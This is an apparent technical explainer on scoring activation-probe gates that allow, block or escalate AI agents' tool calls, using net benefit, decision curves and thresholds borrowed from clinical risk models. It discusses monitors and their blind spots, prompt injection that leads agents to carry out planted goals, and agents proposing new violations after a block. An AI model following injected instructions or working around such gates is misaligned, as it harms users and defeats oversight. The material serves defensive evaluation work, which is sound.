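# Evaluating pre-action activation probes as gates on agent tool use

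## What a pre-action probe reads and what a gate does with it

A pre-action probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations before the model writes a tool call and predicts what the model will do. A language model acts on the world through tool calls, which can send an email, move money, edit a file or query a database. A model that makes such calls repeatedly to complete a task is an agent. Nobody can unsend an email, and recalling a payment is hard, so developers want a warning before a call runs. A gate is the rule that turns the probe's prediction into a decision to let the call run, block it or send it for review.

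The usual alternative is a text monitor, which is a classifier or second language model that judges the agent from its visible text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. A text monitor can be precise, but running a second model at every step adds computation and delay. A probe reuses computation that the agent's model has already done, so it adds little enough overhead to check every call. Whether the resulting gate does more good than harm has to be evaluated separately, and the best-developed methods for doing so come from medicine, where researchers have long evaluated models that predict a patient's risk and prompt a doctor to act.

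### How an agent takes a turn

Each turn starts from the context, which contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and everything that has happened so far. Many models first write out their reasoning. The model then writes either a final answer or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments in a fixed format. Anthropic's developer page *How tool use works* stresses that the model never runs anything on its own. The model emits a request, and the application's code carries out the operation and adds the result to the context for the next turn. For example, an assistant paying an invoice might call one tool to read the inbox and, after receiving the email, call another to make the transfer.

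This division of labour allows a gate to run after a call is written and before it is executed. However, Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the application usually sees those calls only once they are complete, so the provider has to run any gate on them. The provider also has to run any probe on a closed model, since reading activations requires access to the model's internals.

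### From activations to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which its layers update in turn. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding (a vector for that token), and each layer adds its output to the stream. The stream has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. An activation vector, written h, is the content of the stream at one chosen layer and token.

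A linear probe turns that vector into a single number:

s = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Suppose h had only three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.6. Then s = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.5. Most probes pass s through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which maps it to a number between 0 and 1. In this example, 0.5 becomes 0.62. Only a calibration study can show whether that number is accurate as a probability.

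A researcher finds w and b by running the model on labelled examples, recording h for each and fitting a logistic regression. The language model's weights don't change. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study what information the middle layers of a neural network hold. It suits the residual stream well because the model's own layers also read from the stream through linear maps.

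The designer of a probe also has to choose which layer and tokens it reads, and practice varies. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, include a baseline that averages the linear score over every token of a prompt. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, read a single token and fit a separate probe for each layer they recorded. Alfano and colleagues built a nonlinear probe, a small recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters that updates its score at every token, taking the earlier ones into account.

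*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) argues that because the activations are a fixed function of the text the model has processed, an ideal monitor with the same text could do everything a probe does, including detecting the model's plans. Real text monitors fall short of that ideal, and a probe may well detect what they miss using little compute. A comparison between the two is fair only if the text monitor sees the same text up to the same moment.

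### When the probe reads

The earliest possible reading is at the last token of the context, before the model has written anything. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) read there in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Therefore I am. I Think*, then repeat the reading at several points through the reasoning. An early score leaves time to start a slow review, but the call does not exist yet, so there is no recipient or amount to check. The reasoning may also change the outcome. In the two main models that Esakkiraja and colleagues studied, the early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning over 80% of the time. A gate that relied on the early score alone would sometimes act on a call that the model was going to drop.

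A pre-action probe can read the model's activations at the end of the context, before any reasoning, or at the last token of the reasoning, before the model writes the tool call. The later reading also reflects what the model worked out while reasoning. If the model has no separate reasoning stage, the two readings are the same. This is the case in Gao's main experiment, where the probe reads the end of the context just after a poisoned tool result arrives.

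Yeats and colleagues read activations at the last token of the finished tool call. This is too late to count as pre-action, although a gate could still block the call before it runs. It is a demanding comparison for a pre-action probe because, once the call exists, a text monitor can also read it and a few lines of code can check the recipient against an approved list. A pre-action probe has to outperform those checks, or its earlier warning has to be useful in itself.

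### What the probe predicts

Papers on "tool-use probes" predict at least four different things, and they are easy to run together.

Esakkiraja and colleagues predict whether the model will call a tool. The label is what the model went on to do, so a high score gives no information about whether the call is a good idea.

Whether the model needs a tool is a separate question, and papers define need differently. Sun and colleagues force the model to answer without tools and label the task as needing one if it fails. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, run each question ten times without tools and label it as needing one if any run fails. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, take the label from the correct next step recorded in a training dataset. Across the four models that Cheng and colleagues tested,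 whether the model needed a tool and whether it called one disagreed on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions. They also trained one probe for need and one for action. In the late layers at the last token, where the next word is determined, the two weight vectors were nearly at right angles, so a good probe for one can't replace a probe for the other.

Yeats and colleagues predict whether the call will be wrong, which covers invented tool names, missing arguments and plausible but incorrect values. Such errors may be harmless, and a call with every field filled in properly can still do harm, for example by transferring money to a thief.

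Probes can also target whether a call is unauthorised or harmful. Gao studies prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, and labels each run by whether the agent carries out the planted goal. Alfano and colleagues look for harmful cyber requests and harmful assistance, as defined by a written policy. Tatsat and Shater's "Tool-Risk" probe measures the stakes of an action, not whether the user authorised it. It sorts actions by type, with read-only lookups in the low tier and outbound messages in the high tier, so an email that the user asked for still counts as high risk.

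Permission is hard to judge because an authorized call often looks the same as an unauthorized one. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, built 123 pairs of cases to isolate this problem. Both cases in a pair have the same call and the same instruction, but the instruction comes from the user in one and from untrusted tool output in the other. A monitor given only the call can do no better than chance on these pairs.

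Only a prediction that a call is unauthorised or harmful can justify a block by itself. A predicted error is a reason to return the call for correction, or to block it if the mistake would be hard to reverse. A prediction that no tool is needed can be used to save money. Sun and colleagues do this by starting the model's reply with a sentence that steers it towards answering directly. A developer can at most use a prediction that a call is coming to decide when to start a slower check. Excellent results on predicting tool calls are therefore not evidence that a probe can spot the harmful ones.

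### The gate and its errors

Ray defines a gate as a function that takes the actions already carried out, the proposed action and one or more scores, and returns a decision before the proposed action takes effect. The three outputs that matter for a probe-driven gate are allow, block and escalate. Escalating holds the call until a person or a slower model has reviewed it. Because a pre-action score arrives before the call exists, the application must either keep the score until the call appears or stop the model mid-turn.

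The simplest gate has one threshold and flags anything that scores above it. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their system passes prompts that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a full language model to decide. The system screens users' prompts, but the same structure would work for tool calls.

To flag a call is to block it or escalate it. Take an invented stream of 10,000 calls, of which 100 are harmful:

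| | Harmful | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate flags the call | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Gate allows the call | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 10,000 calls in this example, 100 are harmful, a base rate of 1%. The gate flags 80 of the harmful calls, a detection rate of 80%, and 495 of the 9,900 legitimate calls, a false-alarm rate of 5%. Only 80 of its 575 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of 14%, so about six flags in seven interrupt legitimate work. At a base rate of 10%, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, the positive predictive value would be 64%.

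Gates tend to score better on this measure in test sets than in live traffic, because researchers include enough harmful cases to study. In Gao's main test, 38 of 82 cases contained at least one unsafe attempt. The share in live traffic is presumably much lower, so a developer has to recalculate the measure using the base rate of the traffic the gate will handle.

Most papers on probes lead with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful call scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. Suppose two harmful calls score 0.9 and 0.6, and three legitimate calls score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The harmful call scores higher in five of the six harmful-legitimate pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance is 0.5. AUROC does not depend on the base rate of harmful calls, which makes it convenient for comparing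 probes across datasets. However, a gate needs a threshold, and AUROC does not measure how well the probe performs at any particular one.

### The parallel with a clinical risk model

A developer with a probe faces much the same decision as a doctor with a risk model. Suppose the model estimates the chance that a lump is malignant. The doctor leaves the lump alone if the chance is very low, operates if it is high, and orders a biopsy if it is in between. Unnecessary surgery harms patients, much as a block harms legitimate work. A biopsy, like a review, takes time and money but provides information. Clinical researchers therefore judge a model by its net benefit, not just by how well it ranks patients. Net benefit scores the decisions the model leads to at a threshold probability, which is the risk at which the expected harms of acting and of not acting are equal.

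The parallel is imperfect, partly because an agent acts many times in one task. If a legitimate task gives the gate n independent chances to raise a false alarm, each with probability p, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 5%, Gao calculates a chance of 22.6% over five calls, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. The chance is lower if alarms cluster within a task, but never below 5%. A false-alarm rate therefore means little without a stated alarm unit, which may be a call, an episode or a whole user task.

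An agent can also react to the gate, because a blocked call can leave a trace in its context, which affects its next proposal. In a minimal example from Ray, two agents behave identically when nothing stops them, and the same monitor separates their calls equally well. After a block, one ends the task safely and the other proposes a new violation, so no amount of data recorded without a gate can distinguish them. Ray also ran 389 tasks with and without a gate. In 34 of them an attack succeeded only when the gate was off, and in 5 only when it was on. That gate used a text monitor, but an agent reacts to the block regardless of what kind of score triggered it.

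## Scoring a gate by net benefit at a chosen threshold

Net benefit scores a gate from the number of unauthorised calls it stops and the number of false alarms it raises on a labelled set of calls. The score also depends on how many false alarms are acceptable for each unauthorised call stopped, a judgement expressed as a single probability. More data about the probe won't settle that judgement, because it depends on what the developer and the user stand to lose.

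### The threshold probability

Take a gate that can only allow or block a call. Let P be the gain from blocking an unauthorised call, compared with letting it run, and let L be the loss from blocking a legitimate one. If a call has probability p of being unauthorised, blocking it has an expected gain of pP and an expected loss of (1 − p)L, so the gate should block when

pP > (1 − p)L

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)P gives p/(1 − p) > L/P. The two sides are equal when p is

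p_t = L/(L + P)

which is the threshold probability. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, use the same argument for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to P. A developer who would accept 19 blocked legitimate payments to stop one fraudulent one has set P at 19 times L, which gives a threshold of 1/20, or 5%. If the developer would accept 49, the threshold is 2%. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical parallel. Statins do little harm to people who turn out not to need them, so a low threshold makes sense, whereas major surgery calls for a high one.

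P is the gain from blocking the call, which can be smaller than the harm the call would have done. For example, the bank might have reversed the payment anyway, or the agent might transfer the money another way after the block.

### From the threshold to net benefit

Suppose a gate handles N calls. It blocks TP unauthorised calls (true positives) and FP legitimate ones (false positives), so its total value, compared with having no gate, is TP × P − FP × L. Dividing by N gives the value per call. Dividing by P as well removes the need to know either cost in absolute terms, and since L/P equals p_t/(1 − p_t), the result is

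net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p_t/(1 − p_t)

The formula originated in a nineteenth-century argument about tornado forecasts, which Beh (2024) reconstructs in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*. In 1884 Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Service published a check of his own forecasts. His April data covered 934 forecasts, in which he predicted 25 tornadoes, of which 11 occurred, and missed 3 others. He scored 98.2% by his own measure, the share of forecasts that were correct, but a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have scored 98.5%.

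The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce replied the same year with two better measures. One is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which gives Finley 0.77 but doesn't account for profit or loss. The other, as Rousson and Zumbrunn point out, is the average profit per prediction, or (TP × P − FP × L)/N. Vickers and Elkin divided this by P and introduced it to medicine in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They wanted a measure that reflected clinical consequences but needed only the data used to test the model. Their example was a model predicting whether prostate cancer had spread to the seminal vesicles.

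### Two gates on the same traffic

In an invented stream of 10,000 calls, 100 are unauthorised. Gate A detects 90% of these with a false-alarm rate of 10%, and Gate B detects 60% with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised calls blocked (of 100) | 90 | 60 |
| Legitimate calls blocked (of 9,900) | 990 | 99 |
| Share of blocked calls that are unauthorised | 8.3% | 37.7% |
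| Share of allowed calls that are unauthorised | 0.11% | 0.41% |

At a threshold probability of 5%, each false block counts for 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, of an unauthorised call stopped. The scores are:

Gate A: 0.0090 − 0.0990/19 = 0.0038

Gate B: 0.0060 − 0.0099/19 = 0.0055

Net benefit is measured in unauthorised calls stopped. Over 10,000 calls, gate B has the same net benefit as a gate that stops 55 unauthorised calls and never blocks a legitimate one. For gate A, the figure is 38. The difference of 17 is equivalent to about 320 false blocks, since 19 false blocks offset one unauthorised call stopped.

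At a threshold of 2%, the order reverses, and A scores 0.0070 to B's 0.0058. Gate A stops 30 more unauthorised calls than B but also blocks 891 more legitimate ones, so only 3.3% of its 921 extra blocks are correct. The two gates therefore score equally when p_t is about 3.3%. Moving from B to A is worthwhile only below that threshold, that is, when the developer would accept about 30 more false blocks to stop one more unauthorised call.

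### Blocking everything and blocking nothing

A gate also has to achieve a higher net benefit than the policies that need no probe. One is to block nothing, which has a net benefit of zero. Another is to block everything, which amounts to taking the tool away from the agent and is sometimes the right choice.

| Threshold probability | Gate A | Gate B | Block everything | Block nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
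| 0.1% | 0.0089 | 0.0060 | 0.0090 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.0070 | 0.0058 | −0.0102 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.0038 | 0.0055 | −0.0421 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.0020 | 0.0049 | −0.1000 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.0570 | −0.0006 | −0.6500 | 0 |

The points at which the best policy changes can be read off the gates' error counts, as Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, shows. Let s be the share of calls that the gate flags. Then

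net benefit = s/(1 − p_t) × (positive predictive value − p_t)

Gate A flags 10.8% of calls, and 8.3% of those are unauthorised. At p_t = 5% the formula gives 0.108/0.95 × (0.083 − 0.05), which is again 0.0038. Net benefit is positive only when p_t is below 8.3%. Above that, the calls that gate A blocks are on average too safe to be worth blocking, and the developer would do better with no gate.

The lower limit on p_t is the share of unauthorised calls among those the gate lets through. A gate beats blocking everything only if p_t is above this share. For gate A, the share is 10 in 8,920, or 0.11%. If a developer's threshold is below 0.11%, even the calls that gate A lets through are too risky to run.

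So gate A is better than both defaults at thresholds between 0.11% and 8.3%, and gate B between 0.41% and 37.7%. Anyone can calculate these limits for a published gate from its detection rate, its false-alarm rate and a base rate.

### How a decision curve differs

Gates A and B each have one fixed cut-off, so their scores in the table vary only with the weight on a false block. A decision curve also varies the cut-off. At each value of p_t, the evaluator flags the calls whose predicted risk is at least p_t, recounts the true and false positives, and plots the net benefit alongside the lines for blocking everything and blocking nothing. This works only if the probe's output is a reasonable estimate of risk. A probe that overestimates risk will flag too many calls at a given threshold.

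Rousson and Zumbrunn show that a fixed cut-off can reduce net benefit. They modelled death from coronary heart disease among 4,658 people in the Framingham Heart Study, 30% of whom died of it within 30 years. When the cut-off followed p_t, the fuller of their two models beat both defaults for thresholds between about 15% and 50%. When they instead fixed the cut-off at 30.6%, the value that maximised the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, net benefit quickly dropped below that of the defaults as p_t moved away from 30.6%.

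If a paper reports only one cut-off, readers can calculate the gate's net benefit at that cut-off for any weighting of false positives against false negatives, but they can't tell how well the same probe would do with a cut-off chosen for that weighting.

### Why AUROC cannot choose between A and B

Suppose gates A and B use the same probe with different cut-offs. The probe has only one AUROC, so AUROC can't distinguish the two gates, even though one blocks 1,080 calls and the other blocks 159.

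Now suppose A and B are two separate devices that output only "flag" or "no flag". The AUROC of such a device is the average of its detection rate and one minus its false-alarm rate, so A gets 0.90 and B gets 0.795. A developer choosing by AUROC would pick A regardless of how harmful misses are relative to false alarms, even though B has the higher net benefit at a threshold of 5%.

AUROC doesn't take into account the base rate π or the chosen threshold p_t, but the best cut-off depends on both. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off moves, and Rousson and Zumbrunn give its slope at the best cut-off as (1 − π)/π × p_t/(1 − p_t). With a base rate of 1%, this slope is 2.0 at a threshold of 2% and 5.2 at a threshold of 5%. Moving from B to A raises detection by 30 percentage points and false alarms by 9, a slope of 3.3, so the move is worthwhile at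 the 2% threshold but not at the 5% threshold.

AUROC also assumes a relative weight for each kind of error. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) builds on a result by the statistician David Hand. When scores are calibrated, AUROC is equivalent to an average loss over many thresholds, with each threshold weighted by how often the model's scores fall there. In effect, the weight AUROC gives a false block depends on the spread of the probe's scores.

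Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in a later paper also titled *Decision curve analysis*, describe a comparison of two models for predicting prostate cancer on biopsy. One had an AUROC of 0.67 but was somewhat miscalibrated, and the other had an AUROC of 0.61. A doctor couldn't tell from those figures which model to use, or whether to use either. The decision curve showed that neither model was better than doing a biopsy on every man with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen, unless the threshold was above 30%, and few men would wait for a risk that high before having a biopsy.

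### Putting the right base rate into the formula

Like positive predictive value, net benefit depends on the base rate, so a test set enriched with unauthorised calls gives the wrong answer. At a threshold of 5%, gate A would score 0.447 and gate B 0.300 if half the calls in the test set were unauthorised, but B is the better gate on traffic with a base rate of 1%.

Medical researchers face this in case-control studies, which recruit far more sick people than a random sample would contain. Rousson and Zumbrunn's remedy is to keep the detection and false-alarm rates from the study and bring in the true base rate from elsewhere:

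net benefit = π × detection rate − (1 − π) × false-alarm rate × p_t/(1 − p_t)

If the base rate π is unknown, they suggest repeating the calculation over a plausible range. In the example, with p_t held at 5%, gate A is better when more than about 1.6% of calls are unauthorised, and gate B is better below that. At a base rate of 0.1%, A does considerably more harm than good (net benefit −0.0044), and B's net benefit is barely above zero (0.0001). The correction assumes that the two error rates are the same in real traffic as in the test set. If the cut-off is a predicted risk, the developer also has to adjust the scores, because a probe fitted to enriched data will overestimate the risk.

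### Reading a file and deleting a database

An agent's tools differ enormously in the harm they can do. Suppose a false block wastes a few minutes of the user's time whatever the tool, and count that as 1 unit of harm. If an unauthorised read of an ordinary project file does 9 units of harm, the threshold for file reads is 1/10, or 10%. If an unauthorised deletion of a database does 999 units, the threshold for deletions is 1/1,000, or 0.1%.

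If file reads and deletions both had the example's base rate and error rates, gate B would be the right choice for file reads, and gate A would be worse than no gate. For deletions, blocking every call would be slightly better than using gate A and much better than using gate B. A developer who used one threshold for both tools would make the wrong choice for at least one of them.

*Removable Defects* (2026) argues that when an agent can hand a task over instead of acting, the best rule compares the evidence with a ratio of losses. This result goes back to C. K. Chow's work in the 1950s on when a classifier should decline to decide. The threshold therefore depends on the stakes and has to move as they rise. The paper calls a system mis-built if nobody can adjust its threshold when those losses change.

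A tool's name is only a rough guide to the stakes. Reading a file of passwords can be worse than deleting a scratch database, and blocking a legitimate deletion halfway through a migration could do far more harm than a few minutes' delay. A threshold for each tool is a start, but the call's arguments matter too.

A developer can't simply add up net benefits across tools, because one unit of net benefit means one unauthorised call stopped, which in this example is worth 9 units of damage for file reads and 999 for deletions. Gate B's net benefit of 0.0049 on file reads is therefore worth about 0.04 units of damage per call, while gate A's 0.0089 on deletions is worth about 8.9.

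### When nobody agrees on the costs

Hoessly accepts that net benefit becomes arbitrary if nothing ties the threshold to real harms and benefits. Developers may not know L and P, but the formula needs only their ratio, which they can estimate by asking how many legitimate calls people would be willing to block to stop one unauthorised call. Answers will differ, so it makes sense to report net benefit over a plausible range of ratios.

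The disagreement often doesn't change which gate is better. If answers run from 10 to 25 false blocks, the threshold lies between about 4% and 9%, and gate B has the higher net benefit throughout that range. If they run from 15 to 60, the range is roughly 1.6% to 6%, which includes the crossing point. The choice then depends on how bad a false block is compared with a missed detection, so the developer has a reason to find out more about both.

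Every summary of a gate's errors implies some ratio between the harm of a missed attack and the harm of a false block, even when the ratio isn't stated. Accuracy treats the two as equally bad, which is equivalent to setting p_t at 50%. Gate A's accuracy is 90.0% and gate B's is 98.6%, but a gate that never blocks anything scores 99.0%. Finley also made the mistake of relying on accuracy. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was still the most common measure for such classifiers at two of them.

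Kramár and colleagues set the cut-off for their Gemini probes by minimising a weighted average of error rates. They gave a weight of 5 to the miss rate, 50 to the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts, and 2 to the false-alarm rate on hard negatives, which are the harmless examples easiest to mistake for attacks.

The weights apply to error rates, so a reader needs the base rate of harmful prompts to work out how bad one false alarm is relative to one miss. With one dataset of each kind, the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts has ten times the weight of the miss rate. If 1% of prompts are harmful, a single false alarm is then about a tenth as bad as a single miss, because ordinary prompts vastly outnumber harmful ones. This gives a threshold of roughly 9%. With a base rate of 0.1%, the same weights give a threshold of about 1%.

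### Cost curves and the Brier score

Computer scientists have their own version of this method. A cost curve plots the expected loss from a classifier's errors, so lower is better. Millard and colleagues compare decision curves with a kind called the Brier curve, in which the costs of the two errors always add up to 2:

loss = 2 × [(1 − p_t) × π × miss rate + p_t × (1 − π) × false-alarm rate]

At a threshold of 5%, this comes to 0.0118 for gate A and 0.0086 for gate B, so B is again the better gate. The ranking must be the same because net benefit equals π − loss/(2(1 − p_t)), so at any one threshold the gate with the lower loss has the higher net benefit. Either curve can therefore be used to compare the gates at a single threshold, and the choice between them is a matter of preference.

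The difference matters when averaging over several thresholds. The best-known average is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). It amounts to averaging the loss over every threshold from 0 to 100%. Melissa Assel and colleagues objected in 2017 that no doctor would use most of those thresholds. The example supports their objection. For gates that output only 0 or 1, the Brier score is the error rate, so a gate that never blocks (0.010) scores better than gate B (0.014) and gate A (0.100).

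Flores and colleagues accept the criticism and propose averaging only over the plausible range of thresholds. They tested the idea on four models that predict breast cancer, for which experts have put the threshold for preventive treatment at 1.66%, 2% and 3%. A model tuned for decisions at 2% had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the other three. The same model had the best score when the average covered only thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, 0.000545 against 0.000662.

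The average loss on the Brier curve over thresholds from 2% to 5% is 0.0089 for gate A and 0.0084 for gate B. B is slightly better on average, although A is clearly better at the lowest thresholds in this range.

A developer who needs one gate for a range of thresholds has to average performance across them, and different averages rest on different assumptions. As Millard and colleagues explain, net benefit holds the value of a true positive constant as the threshold changes, whereas the Brier curve holds the sum of the two costs constant. Averaging net benefit is therefore reasonable if people agree about the damage from an attack but not about the nuisance of a false block. If they agree about the nuisance but not the damage, neither average fits, and it would be better to measure everything in false blocks by dividing by L instead of P. If the plausible range of thresholds is narrow, a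 table of net benefit at several thresholds is easier to check than any average.

### When harms do not add up

Net benefit adds up gains and losses call by call, so it counts the hundredth false block the same as the first. In practice, a user may put up with one interruption in a long task but turn the gate off after five. Harm isn't always additive either. If an attacker needs three calls to steal a file, stopping any one of them may be enough, in which case stopping the other two adds no benefit.

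A developer can partly address this by counting whole tasks instead of calls, and setting L and P for a task. Suppose each task has 20 calls, 1% of tasks contain one unauthorised call, and false alarms are independent. Gate B will then interrupt about 18% of legitimate tasks and gate A about 88%. If one interruption ruins a task, and stopping an attack is worth 19 ruined tasks, the net benefit per task is −0.0035 for B and −0.0368 for A. Both gates are therefore worse than no gate, although both looked useful when scored per call.

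Clustered false alarms would make these figures less extreme, but *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports the same pattern for a probe on agents that may leak information. In episodes where the agent refused to leak, few calls triggered an alarm, but a sizeable share of the episodes had at least one.

Changing the unit doesn't help with limits that tasks share. If a team can review only 200 flagged calls a day, each false alarm may take the place of a real one, and the loss depends on what else is in the queue. For a fixed quota, Flores and colleagues recommend different measures, such as the share of the top K cases that are truly positive, where K is the number the team can handle. They say AUROC can be useful when K is unknown. A gate that blocks calls automatically has no such quota, so net benefit suits it better.

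### Sampling error

A net benefit calculated from a test set is an estimate, and it can be imprecise when the set contains few unauthorised calls. Suppose B is the same probe as A with a higher cut-off, and the developer has a random sample of 10,000 calls. At a threshold of 5%, B's net benefit is 0.0017 higher than A's, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.0006 to 0.0028. With 1,000 calls, only 10 of them unauthorised, the interval would run from −0.0018 to 0.0052.

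Statisticians disagree about what to do with such an interval. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) presented a way to calculate confidence intervals for net benefit. Hoessly advises showing the uncertainty, for example with bands around the curve. But by 2023 Vickers and a different group of colleagues were arguing that significance tests on net benefit generally do harm.

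Their argument starts with a statistician who has to catch a train and can take either of two buses. One has reached the station on time in 70% of cases and the other in 67%, and the difference is far from statistically significant. The statistician should still take the first bus. A scientist can suspend judgement about a hypothesis, but someone who has to act should choose the option with the highest expected value, however small its advantage.

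A hypothetical study of 600 patients shows how much data a significance test would require. At a threshold of 10%, using a model to decide who gets a prostate biopsy has a net benefit of 0.1674, compared with 0.1574 for biopsying everyone. The difference is equivalent to sparing 9 in every 100 patients a biopsy without missing any more cancers, yet its confidence interval just includes zero. To have a reasonable chance of a significant result at a threshold of 7.5%, the study would need about 12,000 patients, and at 5% even 250,000 would not be enough. Requiring significance would keep useful models out of clinics for years.

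In a 2019 editorial, Kathleen Kerr and colleagues argued that policymakers need some measure of uncertainty, especially when current policy is to treat nobody. Most agents run every call they write, which is the equivalent of treating nobody. A developer who adds a gate has to build it, maintain it and tolerate its errors, and so has some reason to require more than a slight gain in net benefit. But waiting for more evidence is also a decision, because the agent keeps running every call in the meantime.

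Vickers and colleagues suggest reporting the probability that each option is the best one, which serves both sides better than a statistical test. Based on the sample of 1,000 calls, gate B has roughly an 80% chance of being better than gate A at a threshold of 5%. A developer choosing today should take B and keep collecting data. Vickers and colleagues also recommend value-of-information analysis, which estimates how much more data would improve the decision, and so whether it is worth collecting.

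The base rate may be a larger source of uncertainty than sampling error. The probe in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* caught 82% of leaking calls, with an interval of 67% to 91%, at a cut-off set to flag about 5% of control calls. With a base rate of 1% and a threshold of 5%, its net benefit would be about 0.0056, ranging only from 0.0041 to 0.0065 across the interval for the detection rate. If the base rate were 0.1%, the net benefit would be about −0.0018, and it would stay negative even if the probe caught every leak. A larger set of labelled attacks would narrow the interval, but the developer needs a sample of ordinary traffic to estimate how often attacks occur.

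## When to escalate a call instead of blocking it

With a risk threshold of 5%, a gate that can only allow or block must allow a call with a 4% risk and block one with a 6% risk. Escalation adds a third option, which is to send the call for review. A review takes time, delays the user and can reach the wrong answer, so it is worthwhile only within a certain range of risk.

### The range of risks worth reviewing

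Let p be the probability that a call is unauthorised, B the harm if an unauthorised call runs, L the loss from blocking a legitimate call, and c the cost of one review, including the delay. If a block prevents all the harm, B is the same as P, the gain from blocking. For a reviewer who never makes a mistake, the expected losses are:

allow: pB

block: (1 − p)L

escalate: c

Escalating beats allowing when p is above c/B, and beats blocking when p is below 1 − c/L. The gate should therefore escalate when

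c/B < p < 1 − c/L

This band exists only if c/B is smaller than 1 − c/L, which rearranges to

c < BL/(B + L)

The right-hand side is the expected loss at the threshold probability L/(B + L), where allowing and blocking have the same expected loss. If the loss from a review is greater than this, escalating is never worthwhile.

If B = 19 and L = 1, the threshold is the familiar 5%. Setting c = 0.2 makes five reviews as bad as one wrongful block, and the escalation band then runs from 0.2/19, or about 1.05%, to 80%. With the same B and L, review is worthwhile for some calls as long as c is below 0.95.

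Pauker and Kassirer derived limits of this kind for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor withholds treatment below a "testing" threshold, treats without further tests above a "test-treatment" threshold, and in between orders the test and acts on the result. Kramár and colleagues' Gemini system has the same structure, with prompts that get middling scores passed to a language model.

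### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Now suppose the reviewer catches a share r of unauthorised calls and wrongly denies a share f of legitimate ones. Escalating a call then has an expected loss of

c + p(1 − r)B + (1 − p)fL

Setting this equal to the loss from allowing, and then to the loss from blocking, gives the new limits:

lower limit = (c + fL)/(rB + fL)

upper limit = ((1 − f)L − c)/((1 − f)L + (1 − r)B)

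With r = 80% and f = 5%, the lower limit is 0.25/15.25, or about 1.6%, and the upper limit is 0.75/4.75, or about 15.8%. Nearly all of the shrinkage comes from the attacks that the reviewer misses:

| Reviewer | Escalate between |
|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 1.05% and 80% |
| Catches everything, wrongly denies 5% | 1.3% and 79% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly denies nothing | 1.3% and 17% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly denies 5% | 1.6% and 15.8% |

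For example, blocking a call with a 50% risk has an expected loss of 0.5. Escalating it has a higher expected loss, because there is a 10% chance that the call is unauthorised and the reviewer approves it, which alone adds 1.9. Even if the reviews themselves added no loss, the upper limit would rise only to 20%.

A band now exists only if c < (r − f) × BL/(B + L). The factor r − f is the reviewer's detection rate minus false-alarm rate, which is Peirce's first measure. In the example, r − f is 0.75, so the review cost c must be less than about 0.71.

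This reviewer is of little use for the most dangerous tools. If an unauthorised database deletion does 999 units of harm and the other figures stay the same, the band runs from 0.03% to 0.37%. The gate should then block a deletion with a 1% risk without review, unless the reviewer can catch at least 93% of unauthorised deletions. Human approval is safer than a block only if blocking does serious harm of its own, though developers often treat approval as the safe option for high-stakes actions. Ray similarly points out that formal guarantees for gates extend to human escalation only if the human is an oracle who never approves a violation.

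Medicine has the same pattern. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reports thresholds for hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, based on doctors' decisions about hypothetical cases. For a stable patient, a rapid genetic test was worth doing when the risk of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97%. For an unstable patient, who might die if left untreated, the range was 0.08% to 23%. Above 23%, a negative result would not be enough to justify withholding treatment.

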